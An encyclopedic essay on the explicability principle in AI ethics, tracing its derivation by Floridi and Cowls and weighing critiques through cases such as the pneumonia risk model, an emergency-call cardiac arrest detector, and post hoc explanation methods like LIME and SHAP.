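# The Principle of Explicability in AI Ethics

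## What the principle says and how it was derived

Explicability is one of five principles in a framework for the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). It requires the people who build and use an AI system to ensure that others can understand how the system works and that someone is accountable for the way it works. *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018) proposed it as an addition to four principles from medical ethics. *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (Floridi and Cowls, 2019) is devoted to the derivation. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher then at the Oxford Internet Institute, chaired AI4People, a European forum on the social impact of AI that began work in February 2018. Josh Cowls was its rapporteur.

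Floridi and Cowls pair each demand with a question. Intelligibility is the answer to "how does it work?", and it has to serve both experts, such as product designers and engineers, and non-experts, such as patients or business customers. Accountability is the answer to "who is responsible for the way it works?". Because intelligibility is a matter of knowledge and accountability a matter of ethics, the people who explain how a system works may not be the ones who take responsibility for it.

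### Why AI systems are hard to understand

A conventional computer program follows instructions that one programmer wrote and another can read. In machine learning, developers choose a general form of model, supply examples, and run a procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples well. A deep neural network has many layers of these numbers, and a single number may affect many outputs without corresponding to any reason a person would recognise.

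Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, uses the researcher Jenna Burrell's division of opaque systems into three kinds. Some are opaque because their owners keep them secret, and some because most people lack the training to understand them. Others are opaque even to engineers with full access, because the mathematics that fits a model to data in a very large number of dimensions does not proceed in steps that are meaningful to people. Disclosure removes secrecy, and a plain-language account partly makes up for a lack of training, but neither helps much when the engineers themselves cannot follow the model.

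### Six documents and 47 principles

Floridi and Cowls started from a glut of ethical codes. Companies, governments and professional bodies were all issuing principles for AI, and the two authors feared that the codes would either repeat or contradict one another, leaving organisations free to shop in a "market for principles" for the set that suited them. They therefore compared the best-known codes to see whether a common core existed. Their template was principlism, the approach to bioethics that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress built on four principles:

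- Beneficence asks doctors to do good. For AI, Floridi and Cowls stretch it to cover well-being, human dignity and the state of the planet.
- Non-maleficence forbids doing harm, which in AI takes in breaches of privacy, misuse and insecure systems.
- Autonomy is the patient's right to decide about treatment. With AI it becomes the power to choose which decisions to hand to a machine, and to take them back.
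- Justice concerns the fair distribution of care, and by extension the sharing of AI's benefits and the avoidance of discrimination.

Cowls and Floridi's *Prolegomena to a White Paper on an Ethical Framework*, a first version from June 2018, compared five documents containing 44 principles and already included the fifth principle with both its parts. The later papers added the tenets of the Partnership on AI, a body of companies, researchers and civil society groups, which brought the total to six documents and 47 principles. Each document had to be recent (from the previous three years), relevant to AI and society as a whole rather than to one industry, and published by a reputable organisation with many kinds of stakeholder and at least national scope.

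| Document | Issuer and date | Wording that Floridi and Cowls quote for explicability |
|---|---|---|
| Asilomar AI Principles | Future of Life Institute, 2017 | "transparency" |
| Montreal Declaration | University of Montreal, 2017 | none |
| Ethically Aligned Design, version 2 | IEEE, the engineers' association, 2017 | "transparency" and "accountability" |
| Statement on AI, robotics and "autonomous" systems | European Group on Ethics (EGE), 2018 | "transparency" (in the 2018 papers, "accountability") |
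| AI in the UK | House of Lords committee, 2018 | "intelligibility" |
| Tenets | Partnership on AI, 2018 | "understandable and interpretable" |

According to Floridi and Cowls, the five headings capture all 47 principles, though headings this broad would accommodate most ethical statements about any technology. They had already dropped five of Asilomar's 23 principles, the "research issues", because these dealt with the practicalities of AI development in academia and industry. They also kept only three of the Partnership's eight tenets, leaving out the rest as aims internal to the organisation. Asilomar still supplies 18 of the 47. Floridi and Cowls concede that all six documents came from global initiatives or Western liberal democracies, and they ask for other perspectives, particularly China's. They illustrate the sorting with quotations instead of listing where each principle went, so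 readers cannot check it item by item.

In the right-hand column of the table, only the IEEE document has a word for each half of explicability. The authors' table of results lists the Montreal Declaration as including the principle, but their passage on explicability quotes nothing from it, and the one Montreal sentence on responsibility that they do quote appears under non-maleficence. The EGE's term belongs to one half of the principle in the 2018 paper and to the other half in the 2019 paper. The Declaration and the EGE statement may well contain the whole idea, but the quotations establish only that the codes shared related concerns. The authors themselves joined understanding and responsibility in a single principle.

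A larger review from the same period, by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), treated transparency and accountability separately. It covered 84 documents, 88 per cent of them from after 2016, and found transparency in 73, more than any other principle, although no principle appeared in all 84. The review grouped "explicability" under transparency, with explainability, interpretability and disclosure, and placed accountability under responsibility, which appeared in 60 documents. The documents that called for transparency disagreed considerably about what organisations should disclose, with proposals including source code, the use of data, a system's limitations and investments in AI.

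The two studies are not fully independent, since AI4People is one of the 84 documents and Effy Vayena is an author of both. The larger sample was also not global, as the United States and the United Kingdom accounted for more than a third of it and no African or South American country had a document of its own. *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) criticised that gap and analysed 200 documents from 37 countries. Its starting list also had separate entries for accountability and transparency.

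### The argument for a fifth principle

Frequency in a set of codes cannot show that a principle is needed, and Floridi and his co-authors have a separate argument for that. It begins with a puzzle about roles. In medicine it is usually clear who is the doctor and who the patient. With AI, are "we" the patient receiving the treatment, the doctor prescribing it, or both? Floridi and colleagues call the need to settle this the "core justification" for a new principle. Their answer is that we could be either, depending on the circumstances and on who "we" are. The reasoning from there to explicability runs roughly as follows:

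Premise 1: A small fraction of humanity develops technologies that are transforming the lives of almost everyone else.

Premise 2: The workings of these technologies are invisible or unintelligible to all but, at best, the most expert observers.

The third premise is that, for AI to be beneficent and non-maleficent, people must be able to understand what good or harm it is actually doing to society, and how.

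Premise 4: To protect autonomy, people who decide whether to delegate a decision must know how the AI would act in their place.

The fifth premise is that, to make AI just, people must know whom to hold accountable for a serious bad outcome, which requires understanding why it happened.

Conclusion: The four principles from bioethics need a fifth, one that secures both intelligibility and accountability.

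The premise about autonomy seems the most secure. Floridi and Cowls give the example of a pilot who can switch off the autopilot and take back control. A pilot with no idea how the autopilot will behave can still press the switch, but has no good basis for choosing when. The premise about good and harm is less secure, because knowing what a system does to people is different from knowing how it works inside. Regulators learn a great deal about a drug by counting recoveries and deaths, and they could often learn about an AI system's effects the same way.

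Only the link to justice requires accountability. The other links require only intelligibility, so the accountability half of the principle rests on a single premise. That premise also uses justice in a different sense. Justice is introduced as a concern with shared prosperity, discrimination and solidarity, but the premise is about finding the responsible party after something has gone wrong. A hiring system can discriminate for years without any single "serious bad outcome" for someone to investigate.

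Philosophers dispute whether a requirement that exists to serve four other principles should count as a principle itself. Cheon points out that Floridi and his co-authors never state how binding the requirement is, so a reader could take it as a strict prohibition on inexplicable systems or as a recommendation to prefer explicable ones.

Four of the 20 recommendations in *AI4People*, which are addressed mainly to European policymakers, propose institutions and procedures for putting explicability into practice. Recommendation 4 calls for a framework that would let individuals obtain a "factual, direct, and clear explanation" of socially significant decisions, with separate versions for different industries. Recommendation 5 calls for court procedures for scrutinising algorithmic decisions, including the disclosure of commercially sensitive information. Where disclosure would be too dangerous,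 for example to national security, *AI4People* suggests zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique by which one party can prove a statement true without revealing the information behind it. Recommendation 6 asks for audits that look for unwanted consequences such as unfair bias, along with a mechanism for sharing the cost of severe risks. Recommendation 7 covers redress and requires a clear allocation of accountability to people or organisations. Its suggestions include an AI ombudsperson, a guided complaints process and compulsory liability insurance for some kinds of product.

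According to the paper, redress will depend on the explanations that recommendation 4 would provide. This is true of complaints that require proof of fault, but insurance can pay an injured person without anyone having worked out why the system failed. The two halves of the principle are therefore more closely linked for blame than for compensation.

### Explainability, interpretability and transparency

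Writers on AI often use explicability interchangeably with three narrower terms, including interpretability and explainability. *Ethical, legal, and social issues of AI use in emergency healthcare*, a review of 33 papers, distinguishes them as technical authors do. People can follow the workings of an interpretable model directly. An explainable model is paired with a second model that explains it after the fact (a post hoc explanation). Explicability combines intelligibility with accountability. Twenty-nine of the 33 papers raised this group of issues, and the reviewers found that the papers did not clearly distinguish the terms.

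Transparency differs from all of these. It means openness about a system's data, design, purpose and use. A bank could publish all the code and training data for its model and still be unable to tell an applicant why it refused them a loan.

Confusing interpretability with explicability can affect which model people choose. Herzog's comment *On the risk of confusing interpretability with explicability* (2021) notes that developers who use a black box can buy or download semi-standardised tools that produce attractive explanations. Developers of interpretable "white-box" models have few such tools, even though their models contain more real knowledge about the problem, so these models can still be hard for users to understand. A hospital comparing two products might then find the opaque one easier to understand because it has the better display. Herzog proposes research into tools that make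 interpretable models explicable to their users. A later paper, *On the Ethical and Epistemological Utility of Explicable AI in Medicine* (Herzog, 2022), adopts the full principle for medical AI, including both intelligibility and accountability.

*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) argues that explicability requires the reasoning itself to be structured and open to inspection, because post hoc methods identify which inputs influenced a prediction but leave no explicit locus of responsibility. This requirement goes beyond Floridi and Cowls, who prescribe no particular architecture. It also relies heavily on design to provide accountability. An investigator can examine the reasoning, but that does not settle who has to answer for what the investigator finds.

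### The pneumonia model

A medical case from the 1990s shows how the two questions differ. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project that tested machine learning for predicting pneumonia patients' risk of death, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset their AUC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor.

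The researchers were also testing a less accurate system that produced readable rules, and one of its rules was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later account of the episode, reports that the researchers took the rule to the project's doctors, who thought it probably reflected a real pattern in the data. Doctors regard asthma as a serious risk factor, so asthmatic patients with pneumonia were usually admitted straight to hospital, often to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatic patients the care that had lowered their risk.

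The researchers inferred that the neural network had also learned this error, since it was trained on the same data, but they did not see it inside the network. They knew ways to repair it, such as retraining without the asthmatic patients, but could not tell what else needed repair. For example, pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment, which would make them look safe to send home. The team chose logistic regression instead. That model had also learned the asthma pattern, but the researchers could find the weight on asthma and change it.

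Two decades later Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients, and used a type of model that adds up separate contributions to risk:

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a baseline, each fⱼ is a curve for one feature, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ is a surface for a pair of features, such as age and cancer. Because the contributions are added together, a doctor can see from the asthma graph how much asthma changes the prediction. The model scored 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a more opaque method, so on this problem the intelligible model was no less accurate. The asthma pattern appeared again, along with two that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower risk, probably for similar reasons.

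Intelligibility thus revealed a dangerous pattern before it could hurt anyone, but did not explain it. As Caruana and colleagues stress, the model contains correlations, so doctors who knew how hospitals treat asthma had to supply the cause.

Accountability also concerns who must check the graphs before a hospital uses the model, and who can stop its use. Caruana and colleagues suggest that an expert could delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises risk. The readable graphs make this change possible, but someone needs the authority to make it and the duty to defend it, because a redrawn term reflects a person's judgement.

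Suppose a hospital installs the readable model and everyone can see the asthma graph, but the supplier thinks checking it is the hospital's job and the hospital thinks it is the supplier's. The model is intelligible, but an asthmatic patient goes home with pneumonia because nobody had the duty to act. Now suppose the hospital instead installs the neural network, accepts liability in writing and insures itself against claims. A bereaved family knows whom to sue and may well receive compensation, but the hospital has no graph to inspect and may learn about the asthma pattern only from the deaths.

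## Whether explicability is a principle in its own right

Floridi and Cowls defend explicability because it supports beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. Critics reply that a requirement that only serves those four principles should be part of them. Morley, Floridi and colleagues (2019) come close to granting the critics' premise in *From What to How*, a survey of tools for putting AI ethics into practice. They write that explicability is not a moral principle like the other four, and that it can be seen as a second-order principle linked to all of them. Both sides therefore accept that explicability is subordinate, but they disagree about whether a subordinate requirement can still be a principle with its own weight when values conflict.

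### Deriving explicability from the other four

The most detailed derivation comes from medicine. Ursin, Timmermann and Steger (2022), in *Explicability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, analysed seven white papers and statements that radiology associations published from 2018 to 2020. In all seven, the associations called for something like explicability and gave the opacity of machine learning as a reason. The French radiologists went furthest, saying that a physician who cannot explain an algorithm's result to the patient must not use it, even as a second opinion. None of the seven documents cited a five-principle framework. The ethical frameworks they cited were the Asilomar principles and, in the European Society of Radiology's case, Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics.

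Ursin and colleagues then looked for existing duties that would produce the same demands. Most of these demands follow from non-maleficence. Medical AI can make errors that are hard to detect, so a doctor who must avoid harm needs to know how a result came about, and can insist that manufacturers build systems that make this possible. Beneficence adds a duty to double-check that the output benefits the patient. Respect for autonomy requires informed consent, so doctors must explain findings in a way patients can follow. Autonomy also covers patients with untreatable conditions, who may still want to understand their situation and how doctors assessed it. Justice entitles patients to complain if they get fewer chances than others to clear up their doubts, and to demand a justification if they are refused care.

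On this account, a fifth principle would add nothing. Ursin and colleagues add that longer lists weaken each principle and make the interactions between principles harder to follow. They still think the word "explicability" is worth keeping, because it reminds doctors that communicating a finding takes more effort than disclosing it.

The derivation is convincing for medicine, but it is easier there than elsewhere. Most of the radiology associations hold the radiologist responsible for the diagnosis whatever software was involved, so the accountability half of explicability is settled before AI is introduced. When an algorithm screens job applicants, no profession with comparable duties oversees the result. Deriving explicability from other principles also doesn't settle whether it should be listed separately. The Belmont Report, a 1978 American statement on research ethics that Beauchamp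 summarises, listed only respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Beauchamp and Childress listed non-maleficence separately, although a broad duty of beneficence could have covered it. The number of principles on a list depends partly on which duties its authors think people will otherwise neglect.

In 2022, João Cortese and three co-authors made a more general argument, meant to apply beyond medicine. They define a principle as a general norm for guiding and judging conduct, which supports more specific norms. They argue that explicability relates to principles in one of two ways. It may be an epistemic requirement, something people must know to comply with a principle. For example, every theory of justice requires at least that equals receive equal treatment, and people cannot tell whether an algorithm provides this without some insight into how it makes decisions. Or explicability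 may be a derived demand, which arises when someone interprets a principle such as non-maleficence for a particular case. Cortese and colleagues also consider an opaque system that optimises traffic lights, does some good and harms nobody. They find it hard to say whether opacity alone would be a reason to reject it, and conclude that a demand which does not always apply is not a principle.

That conclusion is too quick, because justice is a principle even though many decisions raise no question of justice either. The label "epistemic requirement" also fits only the intelligibility part of explicability, not accountability. Cortese and colleagues treat accountability as a consequence of explanation, but knowing how a system works doesn't give anyone a duty to check it. Being able to read the pneumonia model, for example, didn't oblige anyone to check it.

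### Three principles under one heading

If the two halves of explicability are so different, perhaps they should not be combined into one principle. Loi, Heitz and Christen (2020) make this objection in *A Comparative Assessment and Synthesis of Twenty Ethics Codes*. The codes they compared ask organisations to do three kinds of thing: control and document their systems, inform people about them, and assign responsibility. Loi and colleagues turn these into principles of control, transparency and accountability, and add them to the four principles of bioethics to make seven. They call the three additions procedural because these activities support the promotion or protection of ethical values. The additions are therefore subordinate to those values, as explicability is, but Loi and colleagues still count them as principles.

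Splitting the principle makes it easier to see what a company has to fix. A company might publish its model's design but keep no record of the model's decisions and name nobody to deal with complaints. Whether that system is explicable has no clear answer, but asking about transparency, control and accountability separately shows what is missing. Splitting also makes the list of principles longer, and Floridi and Cowls set out to shorten the lists. Their argument that blame requires understanding shows that the two halves are connected, but not that they are one principle.

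### The defence from mid-level principles

Adams, who defended the five-principle framework for medicine in 2023, rejects the reductionist assumption, made by Cortese and colleagues, that principles belong at the highest level of generality. Beauchamp has described the four principles as the most general standards of conduct, but early principlism placed them at a middle level. A utilitarian and a Kantian who disagree about the foundations of ethics can both accept that doctors should respect patients' choices, and that agreement gives the principle its authority. Adams thinks explicability earns the same kind of agreement, because any plausible moral theory will hold that professionals need to understand what they work with to answer for injustices and harms, and that knowingly using a tool one cannot understand is reckless.

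A principle about other principles also has a precedent. *Principlism and moral dilemmas* (DeMarco, 2005) proposed adding a "mutuality principle" to Beauchamp and Childress's four, under which people should make basic moral values enhance one another. For example, a doctor who sees that honesty and kindness are about to conflict should try to prevent the conflict, not merely regret it or compensate someone afterwards. Adams notes that the mutuality principle is about the other four in much the way explicability is.

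The precedent shows that a supporting principle is a coherent idea, but the analogy fails on the point Adams most needs. DeMarco argues that mutuality cannot be derived from the other four principles, whereas Ursin and colleagues have derived explicability from them, at least for medicine. Comparing explicability with mutuality does not refute that derivation. The appeal to recklessness is also too strong, because doctors responsibly prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody knows. Many other norms also belong to the middle level. Moral theories widely agree on informed consent, for example, yet the Belmont Report treats it as an application of respect for persons.

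*A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) offers a compromise from engineering. It adapts the safety case, a structured argument that engineers write to show that a system such as an aircraft is acceptably safe. The adapted version is meant to show that a system is ethically acceptable, and the paper uses an imaginary robo-taxi service as an example. The four bioethical principles become claims that the argument has to establish. Transparency is a "+1" that supports them, and it applies to the argument itself as well as to the taxi. Porter and colleagues do not think transparency clearly derives from the four principles, so they keep it on the list without giving it equal rank.

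### Doctors' reasoning is opaque too

A different objection targets the restriction to AI. The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that the opacity of machine learning does not differ radically from what is routine in medical decisions. Zerilli and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, likewise worry that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human ones are. Adams puts the resulting problem as a syllogism:

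- If explicability is a principle, any use of unintelligible, unaccountable decision-making in medicine violates principlism.
- Clinicians consistently decide in this way.
- Therefore, if explicability is a principle, clinicians consistently violate principlism.

Adams takes it as obvious that nobody meant a principle for AI to condemn ordinary medicine. One could avoid that result by denying the opening premise and holding machines to a higher standard than people, as Günther and Kasirzadeh do for certain kinds of situation in *Algorithmic and human decision making*. Adams, relying on work by Uwe Peters, instead denies that clinicians are opaque in the relevant sense. A doctor may be unable to say why a patient looked seriously ill, but medical training instils shared norms, and someone who studies those norms can often reconstruct the reason. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative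 reasons*, adds that giving reasons changes the person who gives them. A doctor who tells a patient "I admit people with asthma because they are at high risk" will often feel bound to admit the next patient with asthma. Software that explains an AI system's output puts no such pressure on the system.

This reply is only partly convincing. Norms explain what doctors usually do, but patients most need an explanation when a doctor departs from the norm. Knowing that hospitals normally admit asthmatic patients with pneumonia does not tell a family why one doctor sent such a patient home. Social context can also explain what machines do, as hospital practice explained the asthma pattern, yet Adams reserves such explanations for people. Peters's point about self-regulation is stronger, but it depends on how often people act in line with the reasons they give.

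A simpler reply is to question the word "violates". The syllogism treats explicability as a rule without exceptions, which the principles of bioethics are not. If other duties can outweigh explicability, a clinician who acts on a hunch in an emergency has not violated it. At most, it follows that clinicians have some reason to explain themselves better, which is hardly absurd.

### A duty that other duties can outweigh

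Cheon treats explicability as a prima facie duty, one that holds unless a weightier consideration overrides it. The duty applies where algorithms are used in morally significant decisions, such as parole or hiring, so nobody owes the public an explanation of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Developers carry the duty most directly, but the organisations that commission systems and the regulators who oversee them share it.

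Several things can override the duty. In diagnosis, greater accuracy may justify an opaque model. Emergency services may not have time to wait for a detailed explanation. A full account of a hiring decision may expose an applicant's private information, and a simple, readable model may rely on variables that stand in for race or gender. Cheon adds that such trade-offs are legitimate only if the people affected accept them. This condition still requires some explicability, because people can hardly agree to an opaque system unless someone has told them that it is opaque and what they are giving up.

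Cheon identifies two purposes of explicability, each tied to a different group. Decision-makers need enough understanding to accept, modify or reject an algorithm's recommendation, which protects their autonomy. The people they make decisions about need grounds for trust. London would say that proven reliability is enough, and Cheon agrees about a pill that has proved safe and effective, provided its users know when to take it. But people judged by an algorithm also expect a fair process and expect those running it to respond to their interests, so a record of correct predictions does not by itself show that their trust is warranted.

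Warranted trust is not one of the four principles, so Cheon seems to have found a purpose for explicability outside them. But this purpose adds little to the four, because Cheon's argument about trust relies on the expectation of fair treatment, which justice already covers, and Cortese and colleagues would count any remaining value of trust as beneficence. Cheon also calls explicability "instrumental", as the reductionists do. Cheon's contribution is to show that an instrumental requirement can function like the other principles when someone has to weigh them.

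### Whether the principle travels

If explicability gets its authority from agreement among moral theories, it matters whose theories count. Mary Carman and Benjamin Rosman asked in 2020 whether AI researchers in Africa should adopt the principle, given the continent's history of having outside values imposed on it. They concluded that it can contribute to the responsible development of AI there. But in *Should we trust machines?*, a shorter article for general readers, they insist that inclusion has to begin when people identify the values and define what counts as ethical AI, before anyone applies a finished list. Barrett and colleagues (2025) started by identifying values, analysing 50 documents from African philosophy and several fields of technology research to find ones that could guide data science on the continent.

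Morley and colleagues themselves describe the view that explanation is the key to accountability as inherently Western. Deriving explicability from the four principles of bioethics does not avoid this difficulty, because those principles also need to be acceptable wherever people apply them. Even a society that welcomes explicability may find standard explanations useless. According to an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, a credit-scoring tool's explanations may be irrelevant or incomprehensible where people mostly use cash.

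### Weighing explicability against accuracy

Much applied work would look the same whether or not explicability is a principle in its own right. *Advancing Responsible Innovation in Agentic AI* (2025), a study of household AI assistants, adopts explicability as an enabling principle and asks for explanations that suit children, elderly people and neurodivergent users. A reductionist could ask for the same explanations on the grounds of autonomy.

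The difference matters when explicability requires giving up something else, such as accuracy. Suppose a hospital can buy an opaque model that finds 95 of every 100 tumours or a readable one that finds 92. If explicability is a principle in its own right, the opaque model's lack of it counts against that model from the start, and the hospital has to show that finding three more tumours in every 100 justifies the loss. If explicability matters only because it serves the other four principles, anyone who objects to the opaque model must say who is harmed, misled or treated unfairly because of its opacity. Cortese and colleagues accept this consequence and hold that explainability should not narrow the range of acceptable algorithms unless one of the four principles requires it.

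A hospital that weighs both explicability and the harms that explanations would prevent counts some harms twice. The reductionist method, however, can miss harms that nobody has found yet, which were the ones that worried the pneumonia researchers. Non-maleficence can cover these too, since Beauchamp and Childress include imposing risk under it, but only if the hospital treats ignorance about a model as a risk. The dispute is therefore largely about who bears the burden of proof. Where mistakes are grave and hard to detect, there is a good case for placing it on whoever wants to use the opaque system.

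Sometimes the hospital will not have to choose between explicability and accuracy. According to *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (2026), recent interpretable models can match the accuracy of the best opaque ones, although the radiology papers assumed that more explicable systems are less accurate. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) argues that training a model to explain itself faithfully can even make it more accurate. Where there is a trade-off, practitioners may not give the two values equal standing. In the interviews for *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026), finance professionals regarded accuracy as a condition for deploying a system, and one remarked that an inaccurate explanation is "just a double issue".

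Explicability's link to the other four principles may also have affected where researchers put their effort. Morley and colleagues sorted the available tools by principle and stage of development, and found the widest choice in methods for explaining a model during testing. They suggest that explicability attracts this work partly because it looks solvable by mathematics and partly because people expect explicable systems to satisfy the other principles as well. They note that in national security, avoiding harm may matter considerably more than explicability, and developers who have tools for only one principle cannot adjust the balance between them.

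## Which decisions need an explanation, and whether explanations help

If whoever wants to use an opaque system bears the burden of proof, people need to know which uses trigger it. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that a principle covering AI in general puts the burden in the wrong place. Robbins also argues that such a principle would block useful low-risk systems, and that explanations are useful only where machine learning is unnecessary. Robbins grants that explanations can be valuable, since a meteorologist might learn about the weather from one, but objects to the claim that using a system without them is wrong.

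### Decisions and the systems that make them

Robbins argues that the purpose of explicability is control. Someone who knows which considerations led to an output can accept, disregard, challenge or overrule it, and can fairly be held responsible for the result. A description of the mathematics doesn't give anyone this control, and neither does a good track record. If the best heart surgeon left a sponge inside a patient, the surgeon's reputation would not explain the mistake. Even a correct output can rest on a bad reason, as when a system flags a man as dangerous because of his race and he happens to be dangerous.

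People ordinarily demand reasons for particular acts. Robbins's daughter owes an explanation if she hits her brother but not if she starts to dance, and it doesn't follow that all children should be explicable. Likewise, refusing a loan calls for an explanation whether a banker or a program refuses it. Many versions of the principle already apply only to decisions that significantly affect someone. Robbins replies that spelling out this condition amounts to listing the decisions that need explanations, and that the principle then has nothing to do with AI.

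This is largely right about explanations, and Floridi and colleagues partly concede it, since their recommendation covers only socially significant decisions. But even with a list of decisions that need explanations, it would still matter whether AI was involved. A customer can ask a banker for reasons and usually get some, but an opaque model needs special design before it can provide any. Some faults also show up only across many decisions. The pneumonia researchers found the asthma pattern in a rule that covered every patient, before any hospital had used the rule. Accountability must also cover the system itself, because someone has to choose the training data and decide when to withdraw the model.

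### The emergency-call example

Robbins thinks a general requirement that AI systems explain their decisions would ban some systems for no good reason. AlphaGo gave its human opponents no reasons for its moves, and nobody was worse off. When a fraud detector wrongly blocks a credit card, the customer confirms the purchase and the bank unblocks the card. The most ambitious example is software that listens to emergency calls and alerts the operator to signs of cardiac arrest. According to Robbins, it is 93% accurate, against 73% for operators, and about 30 seconds faster. Robbins writes that it "cannot cause harm", because an operator whose software misses an arrest is no worse off than an operator without the software. In a footnote, Robbins reports a worry from another philosopher, Seumas Miller, that operators may come to assume there is no arrest when the software gives no alert, and so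 miss arrests they would otherwise have caught.

Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested a system of this kind in Copenhagen over 16 months. It processed 169,049 calls, of which 1,110 concerned confirmed arrests. The software recognised 85.0% of the arrests and the dispatchers 77.5%, a much smaller advantage than the one Robbins reports. It also wrongly flagged 2.6% of the other calls. Because arrests are so rare, this meant more than 4,000 false alarms and fewer than 1,000 correct ones.

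Whenever the software suspected a cardiac arrest, the researchers randomly showed the dispatcher the alert or suppressed it. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of confirmed arrests with the alert and 90.5% without it, a difference that could be due to chance, and they were no faster with the alert. Blomberg and colleagues calculate that dispatchers who followed every alert would have caught 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances, an increase of 2.7%. That may well be worthwhile, but the software can cause harm because an ambulance sent to a false alarm is not available to someone else.

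The dispatchers relied on the alerts too little, the reverse of what Miller feared. But the trial could hardly have detected Miller's problem, because it randomised only calls that the software had flagged, and Miller's worry is about the calls it misses. The researchers also suppressed about half the alerts, so the absence of an alert gave dispatchers very little information. In ordinary use it would be more informative, and dispatchers might start to rely on it.

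Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, thinks it plausible that an explanation could have persuaded the dispatchers, since they could not tell whether an alert was right. But Hildt notes that nobody has studied why they ignored the alerts, and that poor training or the many false alarms could also be responsible. Any explanation would have to be very short. *To explain or not to explain?*, which uses the Copenhagen system as its case study, reports that survival is unlikely after 15 minutes without chest compressions. Robbins is right that a ban on unexplained software would be hard to defend here. But the case for using such software has to rest on the number of lives saved and ambulances sent, and the software's accuracy did not by itself improve what dispatchers did.

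### The catch-22

Robbins's third objection, named after Joseph Heller's *Catch-22*, concerns decisions that do need reasons. Suppose a bank spends millions on making its loan model explainable. The model rejects an applicant because the applicant is short and lives in a neighbourhood where most people have dark skin. A loan officer finds these reasons unacceptable and throws out the decision. The model accepts another applicant because of low debts relative to savings and a high income relative to rent, and the officer approves. But the officer could judge these explanations only by already knowing which considerations are acceptable. Robbins argues that a bank that knows this can write the considerations into an ordinary program, whose reasons are visible from the start. Robbins concludes that machine learning should not make any decision that requires an explanation.

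The argument relies on three claims:

1. An explanation protects people by letting someone check the considerations behind a decision.
2. To check them, that person must already know which considerations are acceptable.
3. Anyone who knows the acceptable considerations can replace the model with written rules.

Explanations have uses besides checking the considerations behind a decision. If the bank's explanation lists a debt that belongs to someone else with the same name, the applicant can correct the mistake without any theory of good lending. Robbins sets such uses aside as serving other ethical goals, because the explanation that gives control has to go to the loan officer. Cheon thinks both loan officers and applicants have a claim to an explanation.

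The officer also does not need a complete list of good reasons to recognise a bad one. A rejection based on height is discredited by that fact alone. Approving an explanation is harder, because the officer needs a view on everything in it. Suppose the model favours people who apply in the morning. This might be a sign of reliability or just of working office hours, and a list of forbidden factors cannot settle which. Robbins discusses a similar case, a diagnosis that depends on the exact colour of a patient's eyes, and suggests that researchers test the link and add it to the rules if it holds. That is sensible, but it means people learned something new from the explanation, and the bank at least knows to be careful until such a link has been tested.

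The claim about written rules is the weakest. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, observe that a law school might agree to consider only grades and an admissions test without knowing how to combine them. Lenders face the same problem when one applicant has debts worth a tenth of their savings but spends half their income on rent, and another owes as much as they have saved but spends a fifth of their income on rent. Both ratios matter, and only records of past repayments can show who is the better risk. Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, adds that people can often judge reasons without being able to state rules. They can tell a cat from a dog, or whether a driver braked for a good reason, but would struggle to write down how they do it.

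These replies defend the use of machine learning, but not always the use of opaque models. With two ratios, the bank can fit a simple formula to its records and print the weights. Caruana and colleagues did something similar for pneumonia, using curves that doctors could inspect. So where a bank knows the relevant factors, the catch-22 still gives it a reason to learn the weights in a readable model. Buijsman's reply matters more for photographs and other data that nobody can reduce to a short list of factors.

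### What a post hoc explanation contains

Banks that keep the opaque model usually turn to post hoc methods. Babic and colleagues describe two of the best known, one of which is LIME. For a rejected applicant, Steve, LIME builds a simple linear model that matches the black box's decision in his case, and reports the linear model's weights. Steve may learn that he would have got the loan with a somewhat higher income. But the black box's boundary between acceptances and refusals is curved, and a straight line can match a curve closely only near one point, so another applicant, Stacey, would get different weights for the same black box.

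SHAP adapts a method for dividing shared costs. Alice would pay 10 dollars for a taxi alone and Bob 15, but together they pay 20. If Alice books first she adds 10 dollars to the fare, and if she joins Bob she adds 5, so her share is the average:

(10 + 5) / 2 = 7.5 dollars

Bob's share is (15 + 10) / 2 = 12.5 dollars. SHAP treats the features of a loan application as the passengers and the model's prediction as the fare. The shares add up correctly, but they divide credit among the features and don't record how the model reached its answer. Babic and Cohen, in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, call post hoc methods "insincere-by-design" and would prefer that people face the drawbacks of using readable models.

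Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, reaches a similar conclusion by sorting outputs by whether anyone can verify them. A biopsy shows whether a mole is cancerous, and the result of a chess game shows whether a move was good. Here an explanation may teach researchers or players something, but Robbins thinks it has no ethical value because people can check the output directly. Nobody can verify that a hiring system chose the best candidate, because the firm may have passed over someone better even if the new employee does well. Text from generative AI is also hard to call correct, although readers can check its factual claims.

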